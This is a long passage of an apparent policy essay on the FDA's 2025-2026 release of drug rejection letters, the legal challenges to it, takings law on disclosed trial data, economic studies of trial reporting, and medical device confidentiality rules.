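
The lawsuits over Exondys 51 and the Covid vaccines were about files that companies had written. In 2025 the FDA began publishing, without waiting for a request, the complete response letters (CRLs) it writes to explain why it has not approved a drug. The letters are far shorter than study reports. Some drug companies object because each letter discusses an application that FDA regulations treat as secret until approval.

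### What companies say about a rejection

For decades the public learned about most rejections from the rejected company, if at all. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie, then at the FDA, and his colleagues compared 61 complete response letters with the sponsors' press releases. The letters contained 687 reasons for not approving the drugs, and the press releases reflected 93 of them, about 14 percent, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a guest column in Life Science Leader by Josh Morrison, who heads the advocacy group 1Day Sooner.

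That percentage alone doesn't prove that companies misled anyone, because the letters averaged about 11 reasons each, some of them presumably minor, and nobody expects a press release to list them all. Two narrower findings are more troubling. Only 59 percent of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial had a matching press release that said so. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among people who took the drug, and only one of the press releases mentioned it. Seven is a small number, but companies are unlikely to have considered extra deaths a minor detail. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) gives these figures, though it mistakenly attaches them to letters that the FDA released in 2025.

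A second FDA study looked at refuse-to-file letters, which reject applications at an earlier stage. The agency takes up to 60 days to check that a new application is complete enough to review, and sends one of these letters if it isn't. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined all 103 letters the agency sent in response to 2,475 applications from 2008 to 2017. Two researchers independently sorted the reasons in each letter, then searched press releases and filings with the US securities regulator for any mention of them.

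| | 2015 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of letter | Complete response | Refuse-to-file |
| Letters examined | 61 | 103 |
| Reasons the FDA gave | 687 | 644 |
| Reasons the companies disclosed | 93 (14%) | 35 (5%) |
| Safety and efficacy concerns the companies disclosed | About 15% | 11 of 196 (6%) |

About 85 percent of the FDA's reasons for refusal concerned science, such as missing evidence that the drug worked. Yet companies disclosed the existence of only 16 of the 103 letters, and none released a letter in full. Companies whose shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35, which suggests that companies disclose letters mainly when they have shareholders to inform. The FDA later posted 29 of the letters after approving the drugs, typically almost three years after it had sent the letters. As of July 2019, 66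 letters were still secret.

Chahal and colleagues acknowledge that sorting reasons involves judgment, although the two researchers agreed 91 percent of the time. They did not search the foreign filings of companies based abroad, so they may have missed some disclosures. But they counted even a vague or partial mention as disclosure, which makes the companies look more open than they were. Both studies have a more basic limitation, which is that only FDA staff could carry them out. The agency had an interest in showing that companies hid its criticisms, and no outsider could check the work while the letters were secret. Now that the FDA publishes letters, anyone can repeat the 2015 comparison.

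In 2010 the FDA's transparency task force had proposed releasing both kinds of letter when the agency issued them. Industry objected that they contained confidential business information, and the FDA never acted on the proposal. At his confirmation hearing as commissioner, Scott Gottlieb spoke in favor of publishing complete response letters (CRLs), but he then decided against it. He later wrote on Twitter that the obstacle had been resources, not industry objections: "It would take lot of people power to redact CRLs for release." The vaccine litigation shows that redaction can be expensive, though a letter takes much less work than a vaccine file.

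### The releases, the pause and the October roadmap

The FDA changed course under Marty Makary, who was commissioner until May 2026. In July 2025 it published a first batch of more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024. All the letters concerned products the agency had since approved, and most were already public in the approval files, as Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The main improvement was that readers could now find the letters in one database, openFDA, without looking up each drug separately.

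The more significant change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters, sent since the start of 2024, about applications that were still pending or that sponsors had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them, with company names but without trade secrets, confidential commercial information or private personal details. According to BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters*, many of the released letters were heavily redacted or described rejections that the public already knew about.

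One company in the batch, Capricor Therapeutics, complained that the FDA had given it no warning and had misinterpreted data on its cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease that Exondys 51 treats. When the FDA rejected Disc's rare disease drug bitopertin in February 2026, Disc instead published the letter itself, along with its announcement. Its chief executive called such openness "a new standard", according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*.

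On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request that almost anyone can send to the FDA, asking the agency to change the policy. The firm was acting for a drug company it did not name. The FDA stopped posting new letters that month without announcing it. The pause became public only in July, when the Department of Health and Human Services confirmed it to reporters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days later, on July 10, the FDA posted another batch. Fierce Biotech (2026) counted 14 letters, the oldest dated April 23, so the batch covered the pause. BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing 'commitment to transparency'* (2026) counted 16.

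The agency was meanwhile trying to strengthen the policy's legal basis. In April, before the petition arrived, it had asked Congress for explicit authority to release information from the letters. It also planned a regulation that would give the commissioner more discretion to publish them and end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* said that the agency planned to propose the rule in October 2026, and that agencies frequently miss such dates, sometimes by years. Some other news reports described the rule as already proposed. Even a proposal issued on schedule would normally need public comment before it could take effect, so letters published in late 2026 still had to comply with the old regulation.

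According to Studna, the FDA nevertheless presented publishing the letters as a standing practice in its October roadmap. The agency has also agreed to share nonpublic information with the securities regulator.

### The position in December 2026

Liu (2026) reported on November 12, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the releases seemed to have stopped again. The next day the FDA sent Summit Therapeutics a complete response letter about its lung cancer drug ivonescimab, and about a week later it sent Capricor a second letter about its cell therapy. Both letters were on the FDA's website by December 2, when Hobbs (2026) remarked in *Watchdog Wednesday* on how quickly they had appeared.

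Any new pause was therefore short or did not cover every letter. The FDA is publishing at least some letters within weeks of sending them, but two letters about closely watched drugs don't show that it is publishing them all. The policy lost its most prominent supporter when Makary left. The agency has stopped publishing letters once before without announcing it, and no regulation requires it to continue.

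Summit announced that the FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in overall survival, and pointed out that no approved treatment in the same setting had shown one. Because the FDA published the letter promptly, investors and patients can now compare it with the company's account. Hobbs advises companies to write their press releases assuming that readers will soon see the letter. If companies take that advice, the policy will improve their announcements even when nobody checks them against the letters.

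### Whether the FDA's own rules allow it

The main legal obstacles to publishing the letters are 21 CFR 314.430, which sets when a drug application file can be made public, and the similar rule for biological products. The requirements of 314.430 depend on the application's status.

| Application the letter concerns | Position under the existing drug regulation |
|---|---|
| The FDA has since approved it | The public may see correspondence with the sponsor, after redaction |
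| The sponsor has given up on it | Safety and effectiveness data become available on request, barring extraordinary circumstances |
| It is pending, and the public knows about it | The FDA may acknowledge the application but not release its data, apart from a selected summary |
| It is pending, and the public doesn't know about it | The FDA may not even acknowledge the application |

The letters released in July 2025 fell into the first row of the table, so their release was relatively uncontroversial. Publishing letters about abandoned applications also has fairly good support. The promise to publish every new letter promptly is more controversial, because most of the applications involved are still active.

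Covington & Burling looked for letters in the last row. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), a post by two lawyers on the FDA Law Blog, reports that the firm examined 127 published letters about unapproved applications and found at least 36 whose applications nobody had previously disclosed or acknowledged. If that count is right, the FDA broke an express rule in more than a quarter of these cases. According to the agency's roadmap, about 96 percent of filings for novel drugs and biological products are already public. Both figures could be correct, since the firm's sample may include applications for drugs that are not novel, and companies that expect trouble may announce less.

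The petition also argues that the FDA violated FOIA and the Trade Secrets Act, and that it changed its policy unlawfully. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, lets an agency reverse a position if it acknowledges the change, explains it, and considers the interests of those who relied on the old position. The FDA's history helps the petitioner because in 2025 the agency went much further than the limited disclosure it had considered and rejected in 2008, and it did so without publishing a notice in the Federal Register or requesting comments.

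Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, made a similar case at an industry conference in June 2026. She said the agency should have held a public process first, according to *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law* (Eglovitch, 2026). She also noted that the regulation has an exception for applications whose existence is already public. The exception helps the FDA defend naming the drug in many of its letters, but it does not by itself allow the agency to release the data those letters discuss.

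In September 2025 the FDA defended its authority to publish the letters by saying that publication complied with Executive Order 14303, in which the president told agencies to release scientific information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. It also cited its redactions. The executive order is a weak basis, because a president can tell an agency how to use its powers but cannot repeal a regulation by telling the agency to ignore it. The redactions are a better answer to the charge of revealing business secrets, but they don't help when the existence of the application is itself the secret.

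The FDA may have the power to do all this lawfully, but publishing before changing its rules was risky. Daval and Kesselheim want the agency to change the rules first, so that the Trade Secrets Act is no longer an obstacle. Until it does, its staff are releasing letters in conflict with the current regulation, and according to the petition, some disclosure laws carry criminal penalties.

One possible reading of the FDA's request to Congress, offered by Amanda Conti, an analyst at the research firm AgencyIQ, is that the agency doubts its own authority. But an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to ask for a clear statute even if it thinks it would win without one. A new regulation would remove the most obvious violation, and a statute would also settle whether the FDA had the power to write that regulation.

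### Who owns the FDA's reasoning

When the FDA announced the policy, it said the letters would help drug developers avoid common missteps. The petition agrees, but objects that a letter gives competitors a "detailed roadmap" for avoiding the problems the FDA found, so they can skip work that the recipient had to pay for. The disclosure rules protect companies from this kind of competitive harm, so by the petition's reasoning, the case for secrecy is stronger when a letter is more useful to other developers.

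This argument sounds perverse, but it finds some support in Judge Chin's reasoning in the Seife case that whatever helps a competitor hurts the company. But he was writing about a company's own study data, while a complete response letter consists largely of the FDA's views.

In the essay *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, Kroetsch (2026), who supports FDA transparency, argues that the rejection letters are useful because they reveal the agency's reasoning, not because they reveal the company's private information. The FDA applies that reasoning to everyone, and he thinks the public should be able to read standards that others may have to follow.

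Suppose a company tests a drug for chronic pain in a six-week trial, and the FDA writes back that it needs twelve weeks of data. A rival reads the letter, plans a twelve-week trial, and avoids a costly mistake. The first company has lost a real advantage, but the rival has learned the FDA's standard, which the first company neither invented nor owns. The length of the six-week trial was probably public already, since sponsors have to register most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.

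The text of FOIA also supports Kroetsch. Exemption 4 covers commercial information "obtained from a person", and the FDA's own opinions do not come from a sponsor. The petition therefore has to show that publishing those opinions would also reveal the sponsor's information. It argues that the agency's advice is "inextricably linked" to what the sponsor submitted, and it relies on the Supreme Court's broad 2019 reading of "confidential".

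Kroetsch concedes that the link is often real. The FDA makes much of its policy by deciding individual applications, much as courts make case law. When a company asks how it would treat a hypothetical drug, the agency often answers that this is a "review issue", meaning it must see the whole application first. He doubts that the FDA could solve the problem by publishing general principles instead, because its guidance documents leave out the detail that made the original decisions instructive.

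Under the FDA's redaction rules, the link justifies removing some passages but seldom justifies withholding a whole letter. In the pain example, there may be nothing to remove. The harder cases are letters that criticize an unpublished result or an unusual way of measuring a benefit, where the criticism makes no sense without the secret. According to the petition, the FDA left detailed and competitively sensitive clinical information in four letters. Those four test the petition's argument better than its broader complaint that almost half of the letters discussed substantive deficiencies, because complete response letters are meant to explain deficiencies.

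#### Costs and benefits of publishing

Publishing the letters may be good for patients even if it helps rivals. Kroetsch points out that the trial and error the petition is meant to protect often takes place in clinical trials, where volunteers bear the risks of repeating a known mistake. He also argues that secrecy favors large companies, which have collected FDA correspondence from many applications, while a small company may have none. A company whose letter is published keeps its patents, its data exclusivity and its experience with the drug. Kroetsch admits that few studies of disclosure and innovation fit this situation, so his view that openness helps innovation overall is reasonable but not established.

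Seife learned that a court applying FOIA could not weigh the benefit to trial volunteers. The FDA can consider that benefit when it writes a regulation, which is another reason to finish the planned rule instead of defending the policy under the old one.

The petition also warns that the letters could confuse consumers or reduce their confidence in a drug that the FDA later approves. That is a poor reason to hide accurate information, especially since the public has otherwise had to rely on press releases that left out deaths. The petition's argument that bad publicity could lead a company to abandon a promising drug is stronger. As Dickos and Butler also note, a complete response letter lists a drug's problems and includes little in its favor. Capricor's complaint that the FDA misread its data shows why a company might want its reply to appear alongside the letter. Companies are free to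 publish a reply themselves, though fewer people may read it.

Temkin raised a problem that would be harder to see. She said companies have already become more guarded in meetings with the FDA and worry more about what the minutes will record. She bases this on her experience as an industry lawyer, and nobody has measured the effect. Companies also have a strong reason to keep talking to the agency, because its advice can save them from a rejection. Still, if they put fewer doubts in writing, the FDA would learn about problems later, so it should make clear which other documents it intends to publish.

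Investors also benefit, perhaps more than anyone. BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA's Real-Time CRL Disclosures* reports that some experts question whether informing investors is a proper job for a drug regulator. That objection is weaker because publication also serves patients, who need to know about deaths in a rejected drug's last trial when deciding whether to join the next one.

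### Advance notice and line-by-line redaction claims

The petitioner says that the FDA should stop publishing the letters, but formally requests a smaller change. Since September 2025, the FDA has decided on its own what to redact from rejection letters, without the notice it gives companies before releasing their records under FOIA. The petitioner asks the agency to notify the sponsor first and allow it ten days to contest the release, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*. If the two still disagreed, the sponsor would have a few more days to go to court.

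It is fair for companies to ask that the FDA consult them before publishing a letter, because a company knows better than the FDA which facts in it are still secret. The European and Canadian regulators also consult companies before publishing their reports. The two waiting periods in the existing FOIA procedure add up to about three weeks, which is short compared with the three years the public typically waited for the refuse-to-file letters the FDA did release.

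The larger risk is that companies would use the time to resist disclosure. Kroetsch expects them to fight hardest to redact the FDA's advice and reasoning, which are the most useful parts of a letter. Notice would also give a company a clear opportunity to sue before publication, and a suit could delay a letter for much longer than three weeks. Dickos and Butler observe, however, that a company that sues to hide the existence of its application may reveal it by suing.

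Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her colleagues propose a stricter form of notice based on European practice. Craven (2026) describes the proposal in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*. A sponsor would have to identify each proposed redaction by page and line and explain why the passage was a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The FDA would make the final decision and publish the letter by a fixed deadline. If the redactions made a letter unreadable, the agency would add a short, neutral summary of why it had not approved the drug. Europe's public assessment reports already explain refusals in more narrative form.

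Requiring companies to give a reason for each line they mark as secret would discourage them from marking whole paragraphs, but only if officials are willing to reject their claims. If the FDA were as lenient with claims about rejection letters as it was with Sarepta's redactions, the notice procedure could undo much of the policy.

The procedure would also take staff time, the problem that stopped Gottlieb. According to the petition, notice would reduce the burden on the agency. Dickos and Butler doubt this, since officials would still have to propose redactions and then discuss them with the company. In his column, Morrison complains that the argument over secrecy has distracted people from the practical question of who will redact the letters and how long it will take. He suggests that AI might speed up the work.

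The workload for new letters looks manageable. The 14 letters that the FDA posted in July covered about eleven weeks, which is little more than one a week if the batch was complete. The archive is a bigger job because it contains many years of letters about drugs that the agency never approved. Lenarczyk suggests that the FDA start with the applications that matter most to the public.

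## Whether disclosure takes property or weakens the incentive to develop drugs

The petition against publishing rejection letters calls them a "roadmap" for competitors, and drug companies object to opening whole files for the same reason. They argue that trial data are private property and that publishing them is a taking for public use, for which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation." This claim depends mostly on what the government had promised when the company filed the data. Companies also argue that they will develop fewer drugs if rivals can read their results. That depends on what rivals do with the results, which economists have begun to measure.

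### Monsanto's pesticide data

The leading case is about pesticides. Before selling a pesticide in the United States, a company must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its health and environmental effects. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. In 1978 Congress let the EPA publicly disclose most of this information, though normally not manufacturing processes. It also let the agency use one company's data to evaluate another company's product. For a new active ingredient, the first company got ten years of exclusive use, then a right to compensation from later applicants until 15 years after it had filed the data. Monsanto sued, arguing that disclosing its data and using it to evaluate other companies' products both took its property.

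In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that data can be property. State law determines what counts as property, and Missouri law defined trade secrets broadly, protecting any "compilation of information" that gave a business an advantage over competitors. Both sides agreed that much of Monsanto's health and safety data contained or related to trade secrets in this sense. The FDA's narrower definition of a trade secret therefore doesn't settle the constitutional question, because a clinical study report may fall outside that definition and still be property under state law.

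To win, Monsanto had to show more than ownership of the data. Courts usually decide whether a regulation is a taking by considering the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it interferes with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The expectations were decisive in this case. The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it filed each set of data, and the answer varied because Congress had changed the law twice.

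| When Monsanto filed the data | The law at the time | Is disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | The pesticide law did not mention disclosure of health and safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not disclose trade secrets that the company had marked as such | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and the company did not receive adequate compensation |
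| From October 1, 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health and safety data | No |

The government had explicitly guaranteed secrecy only in the middle period. From October 1978, Monsanto knew that its data might become public and submitted them anyway to obtain a registration. The Court held that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A company that valued secrecy more than American sales could choose to sell its pesticide only abroad.

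The earliest period is the most debatable. The Trade Secrets Act already made unauthorized disclosure a crime, so Monsanto had some reason to expect secrecy. The Court replied that the act did not guarantee companies confidentiality, and that a heavily regulated industry should have foreseen that the government might come to favor disclosure. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point. She could not see why a criminal statute created a weaker expectation of secrecy than the 1972 provision, which carried no penalty unless the person disclosing the data intended fraud. Her objection is hard to answer, but no other justice joined it. Under the majority's view, a drug company cannot base a takings claim on the Trade Secrets Act alone, which helps the FDA.

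The Court also limited what a company can win. It would not block disclosure, because a company with a valid claim can sue for money afterward, and that money covers only the loss of an advantage over competitors. If published data show that a product is harmful and customers stop buying it, the lost profit is not a taking. If the FDA had published the pooled Vioxx trials in 2001 and sales had collapsed, Merck could have claimed only the value of what its rivals learned from the trials, not the lost sales. The constitutional claim therefore does not protect companies from losses caused by revealing safety problems, which are what patients most need to know about.

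The trial judge had thought the public needed no data, because the EPA's decision to register a pesticide and approve its label was assurance enough. The Supreme Court left Congress to decide how much data to disclose, but added that publication lets outsiders check the agency's decisions.

### Cigarette recipes and the FDA's own specifications

The tobacco industry later won a case that Monsanto would probably have lost. In 1996 Massachusetts required cigarette and smokeless tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Companies could analyze the chemical composition of rival brands but not recreate their recipes, and Massachusetts did not dispute that the lists would make recreating them much easier.

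A federal appeals court struck down the Massachusetts scheme by two votes to one. Judge Torruella's opinion in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002) considered the three usual factors. He found that the companies had some reasonable expectation of secrecy, that brands worth billions of dollars were at stake, and that the state had not shown why it needed to publish whole recipes. Minnesota published only the use of certain harmful ingredients, and Texas collected full lists but kept the trade secrets in them confidential. Judge Selya agreed with the result but thought that disclosing a secret a company reasonably expects to keep is a taking no matter how good the government's reason. The court blocked the law instead of leaving the companies to seek money only because Massachusetts had not objected to that remedy on appeal.

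Massachusetts had argued that tobacco companies, like Monsanto after 1978, would be filing their data knowing the terms. But the tobacco companies sued before submitting any data, so they still had their secrets. Torruella also read *Monsanto* as approving an exchange in which a company gives up secrecy for a valuable government benefit, such as a registration and a period of exclusive use. He thought permission to go on selling a legal product was not a benefit of that kind.

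Drug approval is much more like pesticide registration than like the sale of cigarettes. Nobody may sell a new drug without approval, and approval normally comes with data exclusivity. *Reilly* is therefore a weak precedent against the FDA, and a greater obstacle to disclosure laws for products that need no license, including most AI models. In addition, the secret in *Reilly* was a recipe, which corresponds to the manufacturing section of a drug file. Morten and Kapczynski would keep that section confidential anyway.

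A more recent case concerns the FDA itself. Vanda Pharmaceuticals sells Fanapt, for schizophrenia, and Hetlioz, for a sleep disorder. When Vanda applied to sell them, the FDA rejected its proposed dissolution specifications, which set how fast a pill must release its active ingredient, and suggested others that Vanda adopted. The agency allegedly later steered makers of generic copies toward the same specifications. It also asked the companies copying Hetlioz about impurities and the size of the drug's crystals, which in Vanda's view revealed how it made the drug. In its 2023 *Complaint*, Vanda sought payment for a taking and for breach of an implied contract to keep its information secret.

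The U.S. Court of Federal Claims (2024) said the case raised novel issues, and it dismissed the contract claim but let the takings claim continue. A year later it ruled for the government, for reasons set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States*. The FDA had developed the specifications itself, and the government cannot take from a company information that the government generated. Generic makers could also approximate the dissolution rates by testing the pills in a laboratory. Vanda had already made the information about impurities and crystals public in a patent application. Vanda appealed in February 2025, and the appeal was still pending on November 24, 2026.

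If the ruling stands, it will help the FDA defend the release of rejection letters, which consist largely of the agency's own opinions, but it will help much less with a study report that a company wrote and never published. The court did not decide whether disclosing such a report would be a taking, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies may litigate the question again. If Vanda wins on appeal, the FDA's routine work could become difficult, because the agency can hardly tell a generic maker that its pill dissolves too slowly without hinting at how fast the original dissolves. A bill before Congress would avoid part of this problem by requiring the FDA to tell generic makers how their ingredients differ from the original's, and by stating that doing so does not violate the Trade Secrets Act.

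### Data filed before and after a rule change

In *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*, Morten and Kapczynski argue that the FDA would owe little or no compensation if it published trial data. Their case is simplest for future applications, because a company that files data after the FDA stops promising secrecy knows the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. The Congressional Research Service likewise says that Congress could avoid paying compensation by specifying how much confidentiality future applicants can expect. A drug company could still sue before filing, as the tobacco companies did, but it would have to persuade a court that permission to sell a new drug is not a valuable benefit.

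Data already in the FDA's files are harder, because the agency's 1974 rules promised secrecy. That promise looks a lot like the guarantee Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978, although Monsanto's was in a statute and the FDA's is in a regulation. Morten and Kapczynski give three reasons why companies would still lose:

- Trial data rarely qualify as trade secrets under state law, except for unusual items such as a new laboratory method.
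- The public has a strong interest in disclosure.
- The economic harm would be small, especially if data use agreements barred competitors from using the most sensitive data.

They are probably too confident that trial data would rarely count as trade secrets. Both sides in *Monsanto* accepted that much of the company's health and safety data contained or related to trade secrets, and the courts in Seife's case accepted that Sarepta's trial results were useful to rivals. The public interest helps only if a court weighs it against the other factors, which Judge Selya would not do. The argument about harm is the most useful because compensation covers only a lost competitive advantage. If that advantage was small, the government would owe little even if it lost the case.

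The FDA's promise also had an end date, since under its drug regulation the full data normally become available to the public once a generic copy is possible. Suppose a company filed its data in 2018 and the first generic copy could arrive in 2032. If the FDA published the data in 2029, the company would lose three years of secrecy rather than the whole value of the data. Makers of vaccines and other biological products have an even weaker claim, because their data normally become available when the product is licensed.

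Morten and Kapczynski suggest that the FDA open the old files of only ten to twenty important drugs a year, mainly because finding and redacting old records is expensive. This would also limit the number of takings claims the government might face at once.

### The free-riding argument

Publishing the data could be bad policy even if the government owed nothing for it. The industry argues that companies pay for expensive trials because they expect to profit from the drug. If rivals could use the published data for free to compete, the first company would earn less profit. Companies would expect this and run fewer trials, so patients would never get some drugs that would have helped them.

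Hardly anyone disputes that trials are expensive, but people disagree about how useful the data are to rivals. Morten and Kapczynski say that the data have little direct competitive value, because even a slight change in formulation or dosage can make one drug's data unacceptable as evidence for another. For that reason a rival usually can't submit the data to the FDA as its own, but it can still learn from them which dose was toxic, which measure of benefit worked, and whether a whole approach to the disease fails.

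Whether this knowledge reduces the first company's sales depends on its other legal protections. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, and both the United States and the European Union can extend protection by up to five years to make up for time lost to testing and review. Reading a trial report does not give anyone the right to sell the patented drug. Data exclusivity is a separate protection that applies even without a patent.

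| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Drug with a new active ingredient | Five years before a competitor may file an application that relies on the sponsor's data, or four if it challenges a patent | Eight years before a competitor may file, and two more before it may sell |
| New use of an existing drug | Three years, if approval required new clinical trials | One extra year, for a significant new use approved within the first eight years |
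| Biological product | Twelve years before the FDA may approve a copy | Same as for other drugs |
| Drug for a rare disease | Seven years without approval of the same drug for that disease | Ten years without approval of a similar drug for that disease |

These are the EU's long-standing terms, which its lawmakers have agreed to revise. None of the periods depends on secrecy. Morten and Kapczynski acknowledge one theoretical gap, since a rival with a complete dataset might file it as an original application instead of a generic one. They would close it with data use agreements that forbid submitting the data to the FDA.

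Legal protection is weaker when a rival designs a different molecule that works in the same way as the first drug. A patent on the first molecule may not cover the second, and exclusivity does not stop a company from running its own trials. Developing such a drug is probably the most valuable use of published data, but the rival still has to pay for those trials, and patients may end up with a choice of drugs.

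Data exclusivity also fails to cover abandoned drugs, because it begins only at approval. A company that spent heavily on a failed drug may have gained only the knowledge of what not to do, and publication gives that knowledge to everyone. But FDA rules already normally make these data available on request, and volunteers in other companies' trials benefit most from disclosure when a drug has been abandoned.

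Disclosure could still hurt drug companies in foreign markets, because each country sets its own exclusivity rules. The trade group PhRMA has warned that published data could support approval in "virtually every other country in the world". Morten and Kapczynski consider this exaggerated, since foreign regulators decide for themselves how much data to require and how to enforce any exclusivity they offer. The risk remains in a country that has no exclusivity and accepts another company's published reports. In 1978 Congress addressed a similar concern by barring the EPA from giving pesticide data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. Canada's ban on using its published trial reports in marketing applications serves the same purpose. Researchers can still read the data under both rules.

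### How companies responded to compulsory reporting

Morten and Kapczynski wrote in 2020 that no study had conclusively shown that secrecy gives companies a significant incentive to innovate. Economists have since studied the 2007 law that changed the reporting rules for ClinicalTrials.gov and the 2017 rule that extended it, and their findings support part of the industry's argument.

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* that companies suspended significantly more ongoing drug projects and started fewer new ones after the 2007 law passed. The main reason was that companies learned from other companies' failures, and the effect was stronger where money was tight. These findings come from a difference-in-differences method, which compared changes at companies the law affected more with changes at those it affected less, based on how much information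 was available before the law.

Companies suspended projects mainly in response to news of failures, so at least some of these suspensions probably saved money and spared volunteers from pointless trials. Others may have been mistakes, since a trial can fail by chance or because of a badly chosen dose. Rivals could better judge why a drug failed from full study reports than from summaries.

Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, found that the 2017 rule increased reporting, especially of failures, but that research then slowed. They looked mostly at Phase 2 trials, mid-sized trials that begin to test whether a drug works.

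| | Before the 2017 rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completed Phase 2 trials with results reported within two years | 68% | 78% |
| The same, unsuccessful trials only | 60% | 75% |
| The same, successful trials only | 85% | 92% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | Nearly 70% | Under 50% |
| Active sites in a Phase 2 cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

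#### Why a company might wait

Cunningham and colleagues explain the slowdown with a model of two companies that each decide whether to run a trial now or later. Suppose a trial costs $30 million and has a 40 percent chance of a success worth $100 million. Running it now yields an average profit of $10 million. Suppose also that a rival is testing a drug so similar that the two will succeed or fail together, and that the market has room for both.

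If the rival goes first and must publish, the company can wait for the result. It spends nothing if the rival fails and makes $70 million if the rival succeeds. Waiting is then worth $28 million on average, or about $25 million after subtracting 10 percent for the delay. If the rival can keep its result secret, waiting only postpones the same gamble, which is then worth $9 million. Disclosure therefore makes waiting the better choice. If both companies reason this way, each may wait for the other to go first.

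By the same numbers, secrecy costs the companies money. Together they gain an average of $20 million when they run their trials at once, and about $35 million when one goes first and publishes. The difference comes from the 60 percent of cases in which the second company avoids a trial that was bound to fail. Under secrecy, it would spend the $30 million and enroll patients to learn what its rival already knew.

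Companies seldom report their failures to each other voluntarily. Patel (2021), in *Clinical Trial Data Reporting*, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. A company that reports its failures helps its rivals and gets nothing back unless they report theirs. Better enforcement of the reporting rules would therefore be one way to reduce duplication.

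#### How strong the evidence is

Most of the changes in the table come from simple before-and-after comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs or new technology could explain some of the changes, though they appeared abruptly when the rule took effect. The Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted trials around the world, also complicates any comparison that runs past 2019.

Their best evidence is that companies were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results, and that this pattern appeared only from 2017 on. A rule that forces a rival to publish would make a company wait for that rival's results, but higher costs would not obviously do so.

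The study also shows that a rival's failure doesn't always discourage research. Krieger points out in *Trials and Terminations* (2021) that a company learns about the technology from such news, but the competition it faces also changes. Cunningham and colleagues measured how the chance that a company starts a Phase 2 trial changes when the number of rival results rises by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation.

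| More results from | If the rival trials succeeded | If they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that work in the same way | Up 1.65 percentage points | Down 1.17 points |
| Competing drugs in the same therapeutic class | Down 1.08 points | Up 1.86 points |

Companies back off when a drug that works in the same way as theirs fails, but they see an opening when a competing drug in the same therapeutic class fails. These responses are evidence against the claim that trial data have little competitive value. They also weaken the industry's prediction that disclosure simply suppresses research, because companies are right to drop some of the projects they drop, and published failures encourage other projects.

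Cunningham and colleagues measured delay, and slower trials harm patients waiting for a good drug. But both studies concern summary results, which companies often have to publish while their rivals are still choosing what to test. Full study reports released at approval would usually arrive later, when rivals already know whether the main trials succeeded, so these reports would probably add less to the incentive to wait, though nobody has measured this directly. Files on failed or pending drugs are closer to what the economists studied. Publishing those early would prevent more duplicated trials but also give companies more reason to wait for others to run trials first.

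## Secrecy in medical device files, including devices that use AI

Medical device companies can build more directly on each other's work than drug companies can. This is because the FDA clears most of the devices it reviews for their resemblance to one already on sale. The FDA also already receives a large amount of evidence about AI in device files. It has authorized 1,614 AI-enabled devices, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, an article from October 2026. Most help doctors read medical images. The public usually learns about their testing from a short summary.

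### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Nearly all AI devices are in class II, the middle class. Class III includes products such as heart valves, whose failure can kill the patient.

A company that wants to sell a class II device usually files a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it. It must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market. Norden and Rosecrans (2022), in slides for the Food and Drug Law Institute, say the program allows innovation and flexibility. The company often needs no clinical trial, but this means a long chain of devices can depend on a predicate that nobody tested rigorously either. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate can take a route called De Novo.

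Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the company to show that the device itself is safe and effective, much as a sponsor must for a drug.

Under the 510(k) disclosure rule, 21 CFR 807.95 (eCFR, *Confidentiality of information*), the FDA will normally disclose whether a filing exists. A company that has kept its plans private can ask the FDA to keep the filing's existence secret for 90 days, but it must certify that the plans are confidential and that it has taken precautions to protect them. The drug rules don't require sponsors to certify this. The PMA rule, 21 CFR 814.9 (eCFR, *Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file*), is closer to the drug rules.

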